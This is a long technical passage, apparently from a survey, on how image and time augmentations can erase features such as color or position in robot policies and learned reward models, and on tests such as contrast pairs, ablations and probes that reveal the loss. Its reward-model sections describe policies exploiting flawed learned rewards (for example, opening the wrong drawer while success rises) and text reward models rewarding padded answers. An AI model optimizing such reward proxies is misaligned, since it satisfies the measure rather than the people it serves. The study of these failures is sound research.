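Mirroring an image of a one-armed robot also makes the arm enter from an unfamiliar side, which policies can apparently tolerate. *MirrorDuo* (2026) mirrors the camera image, the robot's position and orientation, and its actions together. It applies this mirroring either to create extra training data or within a policy whose design guarantees that a mirrored scene produces a mirrored action. Combined with simple methods for handling visual changes, both approaches generalized to mirrored setups with few or no demonstrations from that side. The policies also tolerated visual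 asymmetries in the robot and the background, including table textures.

This is encouraging for tasks in which only the appearance is asymmetric. It doesn't address tasks in which the correct action differs, such as opening a jar. *Green-VLA* calls its humanoid's symmetry "approximate", and how close the approximation must be depends on the task. A slight difference between the two arms may not matter when the robot picks up a cup but could matter when it threads a needle.

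*REKI* adds the note "MIRROR WORLD" to the prompt of each mirrored sample, which offers some protection against all of these asymmetries. Marrie and colleagues evaluate the policy only in the ordinary world, without this note. With the note as part of its input, a network can learn that lids open clockwise in mirrored scenes and counterclockwise in ordinary ones, and it can still use mirrored samples to learn about grasping or avoiding obstacles. But a network that makes little use of the note could still mix up the two worlds.

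## Crops, shifts and objects near the edge of the frame

Crops and shifts preserve colors and left-right order, but they can remove information in two ways. An object near the edge can drop out of the image. Everything that remains also moves by a random amount, so the network may be unable to tell exactly where an object is. In the cup task, losing an object is more serious than losing its exact position, because a robot that sees neither pad can only guess.

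### How often an object leaves the frame

RAD's 84-pixel window can start at any column from 0 to 16 of the 100-pixel frame, which gives 17 equally likely positions. Anything in column 3 is visible only if the window starts at column 0, 1, 2 or 3, which is 4 of the 17 positions.

DrQ's padded shift is much gentler. It adds 4 pixels to each side of an 84-pixel frame and crops back to 84, which allows nine horizontal window positions. Only the rightmost cuts off column 3, so the column survives in 8 of 9 images on average.

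The two methods also differ after training. RAD's network accepts only 84-pixel images, so the agent can't use the whole 100-pixel frame when it acts. In the code that Laskin and colleagues released, the agent always acts on the central window, both in tests and while it collects experience. That window covers columns 8 to 91 and the same range of rows. The agent therefore never sees column 3 when it chooses an action, or anything else in the outer 8 pixels on each side, which make up 29% of the frame. (The code began as a copy of the code for CURL, an earlier method that combines random crops with a contrastive loss, so CURL probably uses the central window too.)

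The same code has a "translate" option that avoids the problem by placing the whole frame at a random position inside a slightly larger black one.

| Transform | Possible positions | Training images that keep column 3 | Column 3 when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD crop, 100 pixels to 84 | 17 | 4 of 17 (24%) | Never visible |
| DrQ shift, 84 pixels with a margin of 4 | 9 | 8 of 9 (89%) | Visible |
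| Procgen shift, 64 pixels with a margin of 12 | 25 | 16 of 25 (64%) | Visible |
| RAD translate, 100 pixels inside 108 | 9 | 9 of 9 (100%) | Visible |

Raileanu and colleagues used the version in the third row on the Procgen games in place of RAD's plain crop. The only reason they give is that it worked significantly better there. It can still cut off up to 12 of 64 columns during training, so it isn't especially mild. It plausibly works better because the agent sees the whole frame when it plays. This matters in a game such as StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter in which enemies come in from the edge of the screen.

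Padded cropping was the best transform on half of the 16 games. DrAC's mean test score was 132.7% of PPO's when it used padded cropping on every game, compared with 138.1% when it used the best transform for each game. Any harm from losing the edges was therefore small on average, though it could still have been large in one game.

### A crop that fails only at test time

Suppose the two pads in the overhead picture lie in columns 3 to 7 and 92 to 96. If RAD's window starts at column 7 or earlier, it includes at least part of the left pad. If it starts at column 9 or later, it includes at least part of the right pad. Only the central window, which starts at column 8 and is the one the agent acts on, misses both pads.

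One visible pad is enough to solve the task, as long as there are always exactly two pads. If the network sees a green pad on the right, it can learn that the red one is on the left. A policy trained by imitation could therefore choose the correct direction in all 16 windows that show a pad and half the time in the 17th, the central window, for an accuracy of 97% on training images. At test time, it would see only the central window and choose correctly half the time.

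In reinforcement learning, the failure would show up sooner, because RAD's agent also uses the central window when it collects experience. Its rewards would stay at the level of guessing, even though its Q-network trains on random windows of the stored frames and could predict most of its targets well.

Walker Walk and similar tasks don't expose this problem, because the robot stays in the center of the image.

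### Cutout hides objects in the middle

Cutout causes the same kind of loss away from the edges. If its rectangle covers the red pad, the network has to predict "carry left" without the pad in view. RAD applies the same change to all the consecutive frames in one input, so a covered object that isn't moving stays hidden in every frame.

Cutout should rarely cover a pad completely. In the code printed in the preprint by Laskin and colleagues, the rectangle's width and height each vary from 4 to 24 pixels, and its position is random. In a 100-pixel frame, it would completely cover a 10-by-10-pixel pad near the middle in about 0.5% of images. The agent also acts on uncovered images, so cutout never hides the pads at that stage, whereas the central window always misses them.

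The released code behaves differently, apparently by mistake. It draws a number from 10 to 29 for the columns and uses it as both the starting column and the width, then does the same for the rows. A rectangle that starts at column 20 is always 20 pixels wide, so cutout never reaches past column 57 or row 57.

In the cup picture, this would hide objects on one side only. A pad in columns 20 to 29 and rows 45 to 54 would disappear completely in 3% of images, while a pad in the matching place on the right would never disappear. It is unclear which version of the code produced the published scores. But a designer who chose "cutout" assuming that any small patch is irrelevant would be training the network to do without patches in the upper left.

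### Why small shifts help

It isn't obvious why shifts improve learning when the important objects are already in the center, because the agent doesn't need to recognize them in new places. The image encoder is also convolutional. It applies the same small filters everywhere, so its features already move roughly with the image.

Klee, Walters and Platt (2022), in *Understanding the Mechanism behind Data Augmentation's Success on Image-based RL*, trained Soft Actor-Critic with and without RAD's random crops, then shifted test images by 1 to 4 pixels and compared the encoder's output before and after. Training with crops made the last convolutional layer both more equivariant and more invariant to shifts.

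These two results are compatible if the features are smooth, meaning that neighboring positions have similar values. Features that move with the image would be expected to change the output, but moving a smooth pattern by one pixel changes little at any given position.

Smoothness probably helps because the layer after the encoder has a separate weight for every position. If a sharp feature moves by one pixel, it is multiplied by a different weight, which can change the output a lot. The output changes less if the feature is smooth, which may make the later layers easier to train.

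The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that the encoder's output may be sensitive to small shifts because its first layer skips every other position. But a version designed to reduce that sensitivity performed about the same as the ordinary network without augmentation. Applying the random shifts after the first layer worked about as well as applying them to the image.

Smoothness doesn't fully explain the benefit of crops either, since blurring the final features or randomly switching most of them off matched that benefit on some tasks but not on others. Klee and colleagues conclude that the mechanism isn't fully understood. They also note that smoother features give the network less precise information about where things are, so part of what makes shifts useful may also make the agent less precise.

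### When absolute position matters

A shift moves everything in the image by the same amount, so the distance between the cup and a pad stays the same. The network can still identify which pad is on the left, but it may lose absolute position, such as whether the cup is at column 40 or column 44.

Suppose the goal is an unmarked spot on a plain table, with nothing else in view to show how far the image has moved. The cup is equally often at column 40, where releasing it has a Q-value of 1, and at column 44, where releasing it has a Q-value of 0. With shifts of up to 4 pixels, a cup that appears at column 40 could have been there originally, or it could have been at column 44 before the image moved 4 pixels to the left. Both are equally likely, so the best prediction of the Q-value is 0.5, even for an image that hasn't moved.

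The result depends on the distance between the two places, much as the effect of hue jitter depends on the distance between two colors.

| Distance between the two places | Shifted images | Unshifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 pixels | Some are ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| 5 to 8 pixels | Some are ambiguous | Clear |
| More than 8 pixels | Clear | Clear |

RAD's crop moves the image by up to 8 pixels either way from the central window, so its limits are 8 and 16 pixels instead of 4 and 8.

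A policy that only has to reach a visible pad is less vulnerable to shifts. If the pads' positions are spread evenly over the table, left and right shifts cancel out on average, so away from the edges the best output for an unshifted image is still the correct movement.

Any fixed object in view also reveals the shift. If the augmentation moves the corner of the table 3 pixels to the right, it moves the cup by the same amount, and the network can in principle subtract the shift. The width of the black margin in RAD's translate option also shows how far the image has moved.

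### Other cameras and joint readings

Many robots have more than one source of information about position. In *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022) trained a policy on CALVIN with a static camera that views the whole scene and another on the gripper. They shifted the static images by up to 10 pixels and the gripper images by up to 4.

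They don't explain why the limits differ, but the reason may be image size. If the images have CALVIN's standard widths of 200 and 84 pixels, each limit is about 5% of its image's width.

Shifts of the same percentage can correspond to very different distances on the table. If the static image covers 1 meter and the gripper image covers 10 centimeters, a 10-pixel shift of the static image is 5 centimeters, enough to miss a small pad, while a 4-pixel shift of the gripper image is about 5 millimeters. The static camera can therefore guide the arm to roughly the right area, and the gripper camera can guide the last part of the movement more precisely. This fits the policy of Mees and colleagues, which uses both cameras to form a general plan but only the gripper camera to control the individual movements.

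The robot completed all five instructions in a row in 28.3% of sequences with shifts and 15.4% without image augmentation. Shifts helped, but the experiment didn't compare different shift limits, so it doesn't show whether these were the best ones.

Joint readings are another source of position information that image shifts don't affect. They show where the hand is on the table. If the hand and a pad are both in the image, the shift doesn't change the distance between them, so the policy can combine that distance with the joint readings to locate the pad. If the pad has left the frame, the joint readings alone can't locate it.

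Adding joint readings, however, lowered this policy's success on all five instructions from 28.3% to 18.1%. Mees and colleagues found that the policy relied too much on the arm's starting position. In the tests, the arm started every sequence from a neutral position, so its location gave no hint about the task. Providing position through a separate input therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will use it well.

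### Crop size in robot imitation learning

Recent robot policies are often trained with light crops. With crops like those in *REKI*, anything more than 5% of the width from the left or right edge always stays in the image. There is little direct evidence on how much more a random crop could remove before it hurt a robot policy. Two recent experiments instead tested fixed crops, which show the policy one region chosen by the designer.

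*EgoThumb* (2026) presents a wearable robotic thumb that learns by imitation to help a person with tasks such as unscrewing a cap. The full system succeeded in 70% of trials on that task, while a version without image cropping never succeeded. The researchers conclude that cropping is indispensable because it removes distracting background. But the uncropped version also used a different image encoder, because the usual one didn't support the larger images. Cropping may explain much of the difference, but this comparison can't separate its effect from the encoder's.

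*Adapt3R* (2025) presents an imitation-learning method that builds a three-dimensional representation of the scene. The researchers compared no cropping with a loose crop that removed the distant background, a tight crop that also removed nearby objects such as the robot's base, and a crop based on the position of the robot's hand. They expected cropping to help when they switched to a different robot, but it made no substantial difference, apart from a modest gain from the hand-based crop.

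A crop around the hand would be risky in the cup task. While the arm lifts the cup in the middle of the table, both pads could be outside the crop, and the policy would have to choose a direction before either pad came into view.

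## Erased features in learned reward models

When simulator code computes the true reward, a policy that ignores color fails visibly, because it gets a reward of 0 whenever it puts the cup on the green pad instead of the correct one. A learned reward model can hide this failure if augmentation has made it ignore color too. It then predicts a high reward for a cup on the green pad, and the policy's training curve looks fine.

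This can happen even if the policy trains on clean images and can distinguish red from green perfectly, so removing color jitter from the policy's training wouldn't help.

### From preference labels to the wrong pad

In preference-based reward learning, a person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. Training then fits a reward model whose total reward is higher for the clips that people preferred. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

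*P(clip 1 is better) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))*,

where *R₁* and *R₂* are the predicted rewards added up over each clip.

Suppose the reward model's only input is the wrist camera's images. In 90% of the pairs, one clip ends with the cup on the red pad and the other with the cup on the bare table. In the remaining 10%, one clip ends with the cup on the red pad and the other with the cup on the green pad. The designer shifts the hue of each clip by a random angle of up to 180 degrees either way and keeps the person's choice as the label.

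Shifts this large make the two pads indistinguishable to the wrist camera, but the wood grain still identifies the table. The best reward model therefore gives both pads the same high reward and the table a low one. It ranks all the table pairs correctly and performs at chance on the color pairs, so its accuracy on held-out pairs is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

Accuracy on the color pairs alone is 50%. A designer who saw only the overall accuracy could easily accept it and attribute the missing 5% to careless labeling, so contrast pairs make a better test.

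Suppose a policy trains on this reward, scaled so that a cup on either pad earns 1. The nearer pad takes 20 steps to reach and the farther one takes 30. Each pad is nearer in half of the trials, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step.

| Policy | Average discounted reward from the learned model | Cup on the red pad |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the nearer pad | 0.82 | 50% |
| Always use the red pad | 0.78 | 100% |
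| Always use the green pad | 0.78 | 0% |

The learned reward favors the nearer pad and gives the correct policy the same score as one that always fails. Better optimization makes the problem worse, because a policy that happened to choose the red pad more often would get more reward by always choosing the nearer pad instead.

### Success and failure can rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar failure in robots. They attribute it to the reward model's poor grounding, meaning that it doesn't connect the instruction to the right object, and they suspect its training data. They don't blame augmentation, but their experiments still show what optimization does when a reward model misses a feature the goal depends on.

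In the main task, a robot has to open the middle drawer while the upper drawer is already partly open. The reward model, Robometer, estimates the probability of success from eight frames and the instruction. The researchers trained policies on this estimate and used the simulator's internal state to check which drawer had opened. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's true completion signal.

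| | Correct drawer opened | Only the wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on the true signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the true signal. The success rate rose in both cases.

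The usual check on the reward model would not have caught this. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average:

*overall AUROC = λ · (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC against other failures)*,

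where *λ* is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here *λ* is about 0.17, so near-guessing on those failures lowers the overall figure by only a few points. The 95% accuracy in the cup example arises in the same way.

A rising success rate isn't a reliable check either. Luo and colleagues explain why with a standard result for training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, the best new policy multiplies the old probability of each attempt by exp(reward/*β*) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace, which on the drawer task are all the other attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes became more common, replacing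 attempts that achieved little.

Suppose an untrained policy puts the cup on the red pad in 10% of trials, on the green pad in 10%, and drops it in the other 80%. A colorblind reward model gives these outcomes rewards of 1, 1 and 0. With *β* = 0.5, the probabilities become 32%, 32% and 35%. Success more than triples, so a designer who tracks only success would conclude that the reward model works. As the penalty weakens further, success approaches a limit of 50%.

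Luo and colleagues also tested a task that depends on color, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube lies nearby. When the second cube was a slightly different red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two starting positions, regardless of which cube it was. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube started in that position, but eliminated wrong stacks and raised the success rate above 80% when the correct cube started there.

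Position determined the choice between the two reds, much as distance determines the choice between the pads in the cup example. A designer who tried only the favorable arrangement would have wrongly thought that the reward model could distinguish the reds.

### Success classifiers

A success classifier is a simpler kind of reward model, trained on images labeled as successes or failures. It takes an image, sometimes with an instruction, and outputs the probability that the task is complete.

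A classifier can fail to learn color even without augmentation. If every failure in the training data shows a dropped cup, whether the cup is on a pad separates the labels perfectly, and the classifier can fit them without using the pad's color. Color jitter then removes any reliance on red that the classifier might have picked up by chance.

If the failures include cups on the green pad, ordinary training would teach the classifier to use color. With the wrist camera and hue shifts of up to 180 degrees, its best output for either pad is again an average, the share of successes among all images of cups on pads. With nine red-pad images for every green one, that share is 0.9.

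Applying a threshold turns such an estimate into a definite mistake. According to Luo and colleagues, Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of their drawer experiments, 89% of wrong-drawer failures exceeded this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. In the cup example, an output of 0.9 would also exceed it, so the classifier would accept the green pad every time.

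The right labels can prevent this. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier for the drawer task on simulator outcomes, which counted opening the wrong drawer as a failure. The classifier gave those attempts below-average scores, and policies trained on it succeeded more often but did not open the wrong drawer more often.

### Time crops in preference learning

Augmentation can also change when a clip starts and ends. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that cuts both clips in a preference pair to a random shorter length and keeps the person's choice as the label. They assume that people would usually make the same choice after a slight shift or cut. They also write that earlier methods such as RAD had been tested for learning policies but not rewards.

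In their main setting, the clips are 60 steps long. The method draws a length between 45 and 55 steps, uses it for both clips, and picks a separate random starting point for each. If all lengths and starting points are equally likely, the chance that a given step survives is:

| Position of the step in the clip | Crops that include it |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in the middle 30 steps | 100% |
| 10 steps before the last | 91% |
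| 5 steps before the last | 60% |
| The last step | 10% |

The same figures apply at the start of the clip. For most of their tasks with camera images, the researchers used a milder setting that cuts 54 steps to between 48 and 52, which still removes the last step from 78% of crops.

A time crop does no harm if the important part of the clip lasts a while. If the cup comes to rest on the red pad halfway through, every crop shows it there. But suppose the arm holds the cup over the red pad in both clips and releases it in only one, at the last step. The person prefers the clip with the release, but 90% of its crops don't show it. In those crops the two clips look alike, so the label is useless.

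The reward model can still learn from the other 10%. SURF predicts a reward for each step, so it can assign the release a high reward whenever the release remains in view. The crop weakens this training signal without removing it, in line with the earlier finding that a network can learn a feature that augmentation only sometimes damages.

Crops can also train a reward model on a false preference. Suppose a person compares two clips of a robot placing a cup. In one, the robot knocks over a glass in the first step and then places the cup perfectly. In the other, it knocks nothing over but places the cup clumsily, and the person prefers that clip. Most crops remove the accident but keep the label, which then favors clumsy placement.

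The published results are good, but the experiments don't directly test this kind of case. A program supplied the preferences by comparing the total true reward of the two clips. On a task of opening a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while the method it builds on needed 2,500 in earlier work. This gain came partly from the crops and partly from SURF's use of unlabeled clips.

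Park and colleagues varied the amount of cropping only on Walker Walk, where every amount they tried helped. Walking earns reward at every timestep, so cropping out a few timesteps rarely changes which clip is better.

SURF's use of unlabeled clips could make an existing blind spot worse. The reward model labels extra pairs itself, but training uses only those it labels with more than 99% confidence (99.9% on some tasks). A colorblind model is only 50% confident about pairs that depend on color, so it never adds any. SURF draws four unlabeled pairs for each labeled one. In the cup example, if all the other unlabeled pairs pass the threshold, the share of training pairs that depend on color drops from 10% to about 2%.

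### Robot reward models with constructed negatives

Recent robot reward models take a video and an instruction and estimate how well the robot carried out the instruction. Most robot recordings show successes, so designers construct failures from them by changing the instruction or editing the video. Because this kind of augmentation changes the target as well as the input, it can train a reward model to respond to a feature instead of ignoring it.

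In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to predict progress, which rises steadily from near 0 to 1 over a successful video. When they pair the instruction with an unrelated video, the target is zero throughout. They also play part of a video backward after a random point, so that a robot reaching for a cup seems to back away or drop it, and the target falls accordingly.

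Rewinding raised the rank correlation between the model's rewards and the true ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from 0.56 to 0.82.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues shows that scores on successful videos can mislead. Giving the network the position of every frame in the video raised the correlation between its rewards and progress in unfamiliar successful demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the correlation for ranking failed and successful attempts from 0.82 to 0.71. The researchers suggest that the network learned to predict rising rewards whatever the video showed.

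Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) construct negative examples on a larger scale in *RoboReward*. They keep a successful video but use language models to write new instructions that it satisfies only partly or not at all, so it scores from 1 to 4 instead of 5. They also cut videos short, before the original instruction is completed. The table gives the average error of their smaller model on the five-point scale.

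| Training data | Whole benchmark | Human-scored robot attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| All constructed negatives | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Changed instructions but no shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No constructed negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The negatives greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made almost no difference on natural attempts by one type of robot. Those attempts may contain too few kinds of failure to show the benefit. Alternatively, the benchmark may favor models trained on the negatives, because much of it uses negatives made the same way. People checked the benchmark's labels, but that wouldn't remove this advantage.

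After training on scores from the larger version of the reward model, a real robot placed a toy monkey on a yellow towel in 50% of trials, up from 5%, and opened a drawer in 80%, up from 10%. With rewards from a person, the success rates were 75% and 90%.

Lee and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out data predicted the success of policies trained on it, with a correlation of 0.83. They mostly compared the same kind of model at different stages of training. General improvement between stages can reduce many errors at once, but it wouldn't restore a feature that was hidden throughout training, so the correlation doesn't necessarily conflict with the 95% example.

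Despite the constructed negatives, the larger model, RoboReward-8B, also failed to distinguish opening the wrong drawer from success. In Luo and colleagues' tests, its average score was 0.95 for both. Policies trained with its rewards opened only the wrong drawer in 26% of attempts, up from 14%.

The instructions for generating negatives may help explain this. For scores of 3 and 4, the language model must keep the same target object and not switch to another instance, such as a different cabinet door. Handling a completely different object should score 1, but there may be no negatives in which the robot performs the right action on a similar object nearby. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

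Random mismatches are even less likely to provide such examples. *RynnValue* (2026) describes replacing the instruction in 10% of training samples with one from a different recording, then training the model to report no match and no success for those samples. If a video of the cup task is paired with "fold the towel", the reward model can detect the mismatch without using any information about the pads.

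More similar instructions are more informative, but some may also describe the video correctly. If the red pad is on the left, "put the cup on the left pad" is also correct, and labeling it a failure would penalize the right behavior. *CounterAlign* (2026) trains a network to judge whether instructions and robot actions belong together. It selects similar instructions instead of random ones, and it treats the new pairs as unlabeled because some may be correct.

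A reward model can also ignore the instruction almost entirely and still appear to track progress. *TOPReward* (2026) tests this by scoring videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and measuring the share of the normalized score that goes to the correct pairs. Guessing would give 0.05, a version of Robometer scored 0.149, and the best version of the paper's own method scored 0.420. Robometer's low score fits the drawer results, though the developers of a competing method ran the comparison.

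Reward models should still ignore differences in wording that don't change the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that some models give the same video opposite scores when the instruction is rephrased, and that larger models don't reliably avoid the problem. Training on paraphrases can help. When Zhang and colleagues removed generated paraphrases from ReWiND's training, its average correlation with progress across differently worded instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.52. But a paraphrase that shortens "put the cup on the red pad" to "put the cup on the pad" would again teach the reward model to ignore the color.

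### Text reward models and requested formats

Reward models also score language models' answers, where the irrelevant feature may be length or format. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing. The designer could add padded and shortened copies of each answer to the training data, with the same score as the original, so that the model learns to ignore length.

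Giving an answer and a padded copy of it the same reward works for a question such as "Why is the sky blue?" if both contain the same information. It fails if the user asks for an answer of at most 50 words, because a 45-word answer and a padded 200-word version would get the same reward, although only the shorter one follows the instruction. Similarly, a reward model that strips out all formatting before scoring can't detect whether an answer includes a table the user asked for.

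As with the pads, high overall accuracy could hide the problem if few preference pairs depend on a requested length.

The designer can keep the benefit by making the invariance depend on the request. Padded and shortened copies keep the original score when the user doesn't mention length, but if the user sets a limit, copies that exceed it get a lower score. Users who want different answers to the same question can then get them, provided they say what they want.

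## Tests that reveal an erased feature

A policy or reward model can score well on average without using color, so it takes tests aimed at color to find out whether that information was lost. Looking for a problem takes the least effort before training starts.

### Checking altered inputs before training

The first test needs only the training data and a reviewer. The designer draws altered samples and asks the reviewer whether the reward, action or instruction stored with each one is still correct. The reviewer should see only the altered image and decide what the target ought to be before looking at the stored one, because someone who has just seen the original will readily accept a yellow pad as the red one. An image that no longer shows enough to decide also counts as a conflict with the stored target. The samples should come from the code that will run during training, because it may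 not match its description, as with RAD's cutout.

Finding no conflicts in a random sample puts an upper limit on the conflict rate. If a fraction *p* of the altered samples have a conflict, the chance that *n* random samples include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 300 samples without a conflict give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. A random check of 100 training samples would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of *SIGMA*'s mismatched instructions.

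The limit applies to the average conflict rate across the whole sample. In *MolmoB0T*, placing by color makes up about 2% of the tabletop arm's episodes, so 300 random episodes would include about six. Six clean examples only rule out conflict rates above 39% (the 3/*n* rule is too rough for so few samples). The designer should therefore draw one separate sample of instructions that name a color and another of instructions that name a side.

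The audit can miss an erased feature because it checks the targets, not what the network learns from them. It also can't check a contrastive loss, which has no reward or action target. And a person may identify the right pad in a recolored picture by a cue that the network won't learn, such as the new color of the wood.

The training data may also give the network no reason to use the feature. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In its training data, the instruction *ℓ* leaves almost no uncertainty about the task *T* (*H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0*), and in three of the four suites the scene layout *s* does the same (*H(T | s) ≈ 0*). A network trained on data where both identify the task can ignore one of them even without augmentation. The designer's audit should therefore also count the samples in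 which only the feature determines the target.

### Removing one transform at a time

To find out which transform causes a loss, the designer can retrain with one transform removed at a time and everything else unchanged. With five transforms and three random seeds for each version, this takes 18 training runs, including three with all five transforms. That is practical for a small policy but not for most large ones.

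The trials that depend on the feature need their own score, and there have to be enough of them. If two versions each succeed in about 80% of 50 such trials, the 95% margin on the difference is about 16 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 500 trials each, the margin is 5 points.

Karim and colleagues tested the augmentation that rotates their navigation robot's starting direction, and scored the robot separately for different starting angles. The augmentation raised the success rate by only 0.8 points when the robot started within 45 degrees of the route, but by 6.4 points when it started 90 to 135 degrees away. This fits the augmentation's purpose, which is to help when the route is out of view.

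But each version was trained only once, so the 95% intervals reflect variation between buildings, not between runs. Three runs of the final system with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups scored 53.6%, 51.8% and 54.5%, a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the two compared versions varied as much, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2 points from the seeds alone. The overall gain of 3.5 points is less than twice that.

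Removing one transform at a time can also fail to reveal an erased feature if two transforms each erase it. If color jitter and grayscale both teach the network to ignore color, removing only one may change nothing, so the designer should add a run without any color transforms.

Unstable training can also make a score recover after the transform is removed, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the transform erased a feature. Scoring color-dependent trials separately helps distinguish the two causes. Erasure is more likely if only those trials recover, while instability is more likely if all trials recover equally.

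### Contrast pairs

The designer can test a trained policy more directly with contrast pairs. For the cup task, a contrast pair is two pictures of the same scene with the pads' colors swapped, so that the correct action reverses. A simulator can produce these easily. The designer should record how often the policy's action changes and how often it is correct on both pictures, because neither ordinary accuracy nor the rate of change is enough alone.

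| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Action changes | Both actions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the red pad | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks a pad at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Goes to the green pad | 0% | 100% | 0% |

To test a reward model, the designer would place the cup on one pad, swap the pads' colors and compare the two predicted rewards. A colorblind model gives both pictures the same reward. Pairs that differ only in the color of the table serve as a control, since that color shouldn't affect the output. The designer can also show such pairs to users, who may know better than the designer which differences matter.

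*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests four robot policies in LIBERO-Object, where each scene holds several objects. The test keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction to name a different object that the robot can see and reach.

| Policy | Success with the original instruction | Goes for the newly named object | Goes for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
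| π0.5 | 98.2% | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 1.8% | 96.3% |

On real robots, π0.5 went for the newly named object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%. Ordinary success rates don't show this failure. Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets always pair a given scene with the same object, which is a more likely cause than augmentation. A failed contrast test therefore shows that the policy doesn't use a feature properly, but the designer still needs training runs with and without the transform to find out why.

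Deleting the feature is easier to set up than swapping it, but the result is harder to interpret. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a policy followed nearly the same path when a string such as "xxx" replaced its instruction, and *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several policies kept high success rates on LIBERO with no instruction. These results depend heavily on the scenes. When Jiang and colleagues gave π0.5 a random sentence, it still completed the original task in 64.9% of trials in LIBERO-Object but in only 11.7% in LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene.

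A deletion test can also mislead in the other direction. The 64.9% score is well below the 98.2% that π0.5 scored with the proper instruction, so the words clearly affect the policy. Yet the policy rarely went for a newly named object. A lower score after deletion shows that the input has some effect, but not that the policy responds to it correctly.

Contrast pairs need scenes with real alternatives. *InstructMove* (2026) notes that when one object stands out or is the only one the robot can use, a policy may act the same way whether the instruction names that object, names an absent one or is empty. For example, a scene with only a red pad can't test whether the robot distinguishes red from green.

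### Swapping "left" and "right"

Karim and colleagues measured their robot's response to direction words on 389 episodes. They swapped "left" and "right" in the first clause of the instruction, kept the building the same, and counted how often the robot's first turn reversed. The turn reversed in 44% of episodes for the version without the starting-direction augmentation and in 21% for the version with it. The swap also lowered the success rate by 8.5 points without the augmentation and by 4.1 points with it.

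The highest possible score on this test may be well below 100%, because in some places the building allows a turn in only one direction, so comparing the two versions is more informative. The augmentation raised overall success but roughly halved the response to direction words, though chance may account for part of the difference. An audit of the training samples would have found nothing wrong, because the turning instructions that the augmentation adds are correct.

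The same kind of test works for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 383 questions that ask whether one object is to the left or right of another. Mirroring the image reverses every correct answer, so a model that distinguishes left from right should change its answer each time. The last column below follows from the counts in the paper.

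| Model | Accuracy on original images | Same answer after mirroring | Correct on both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1% | 46.0% | 49% |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | 19.8% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1% | 8.6% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | 6.3% | 90% |

The first two models have almost the same accuracy, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B repeats its answer on the mirrored image more than twice as often. It answers "left" to 71.0% of the questions, although "left" is correct for only 47.8%. The study doesn't examine whether augmentation contributed to this.

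The researchers then looked for the source of the left-right information. The vision encoder in these models divides an image into patches and gives each patch a code for its row and column. The researchers mirrored only the column codes and left every pixel in place. The models then answered 84% to 93% of the questions the same way as they did when the image itself was mirrored.

This result needs a control, because with only two possible answers, any disturbance can flip the answer. The researchers located both objects in some of the images and tried other rearrangements of the column codes. Rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects flipped 60% to 74% of the answers. Those that kept the order still flipped 19% to 50%, so a large part of the effect came from disruption. Testing a robot with edited pictures has the same problem, since a clumsy edit may change the robot's action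 regardless of the color it introduces.

### Looking inside the network

Contrast pairs measure behavior, but a designer may also want to know where in the network a feature disappears. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the feature from the output of one layer while the network stays fixed. For the cup task, a probe would predict whether the pad under the wrist camera is red or green. If it does no better than 50% on new images, that layer probably doesn't contain the color in a form a simple classifier can use. The test needs labeled images in which no other property, such as brightness, predicts the color.

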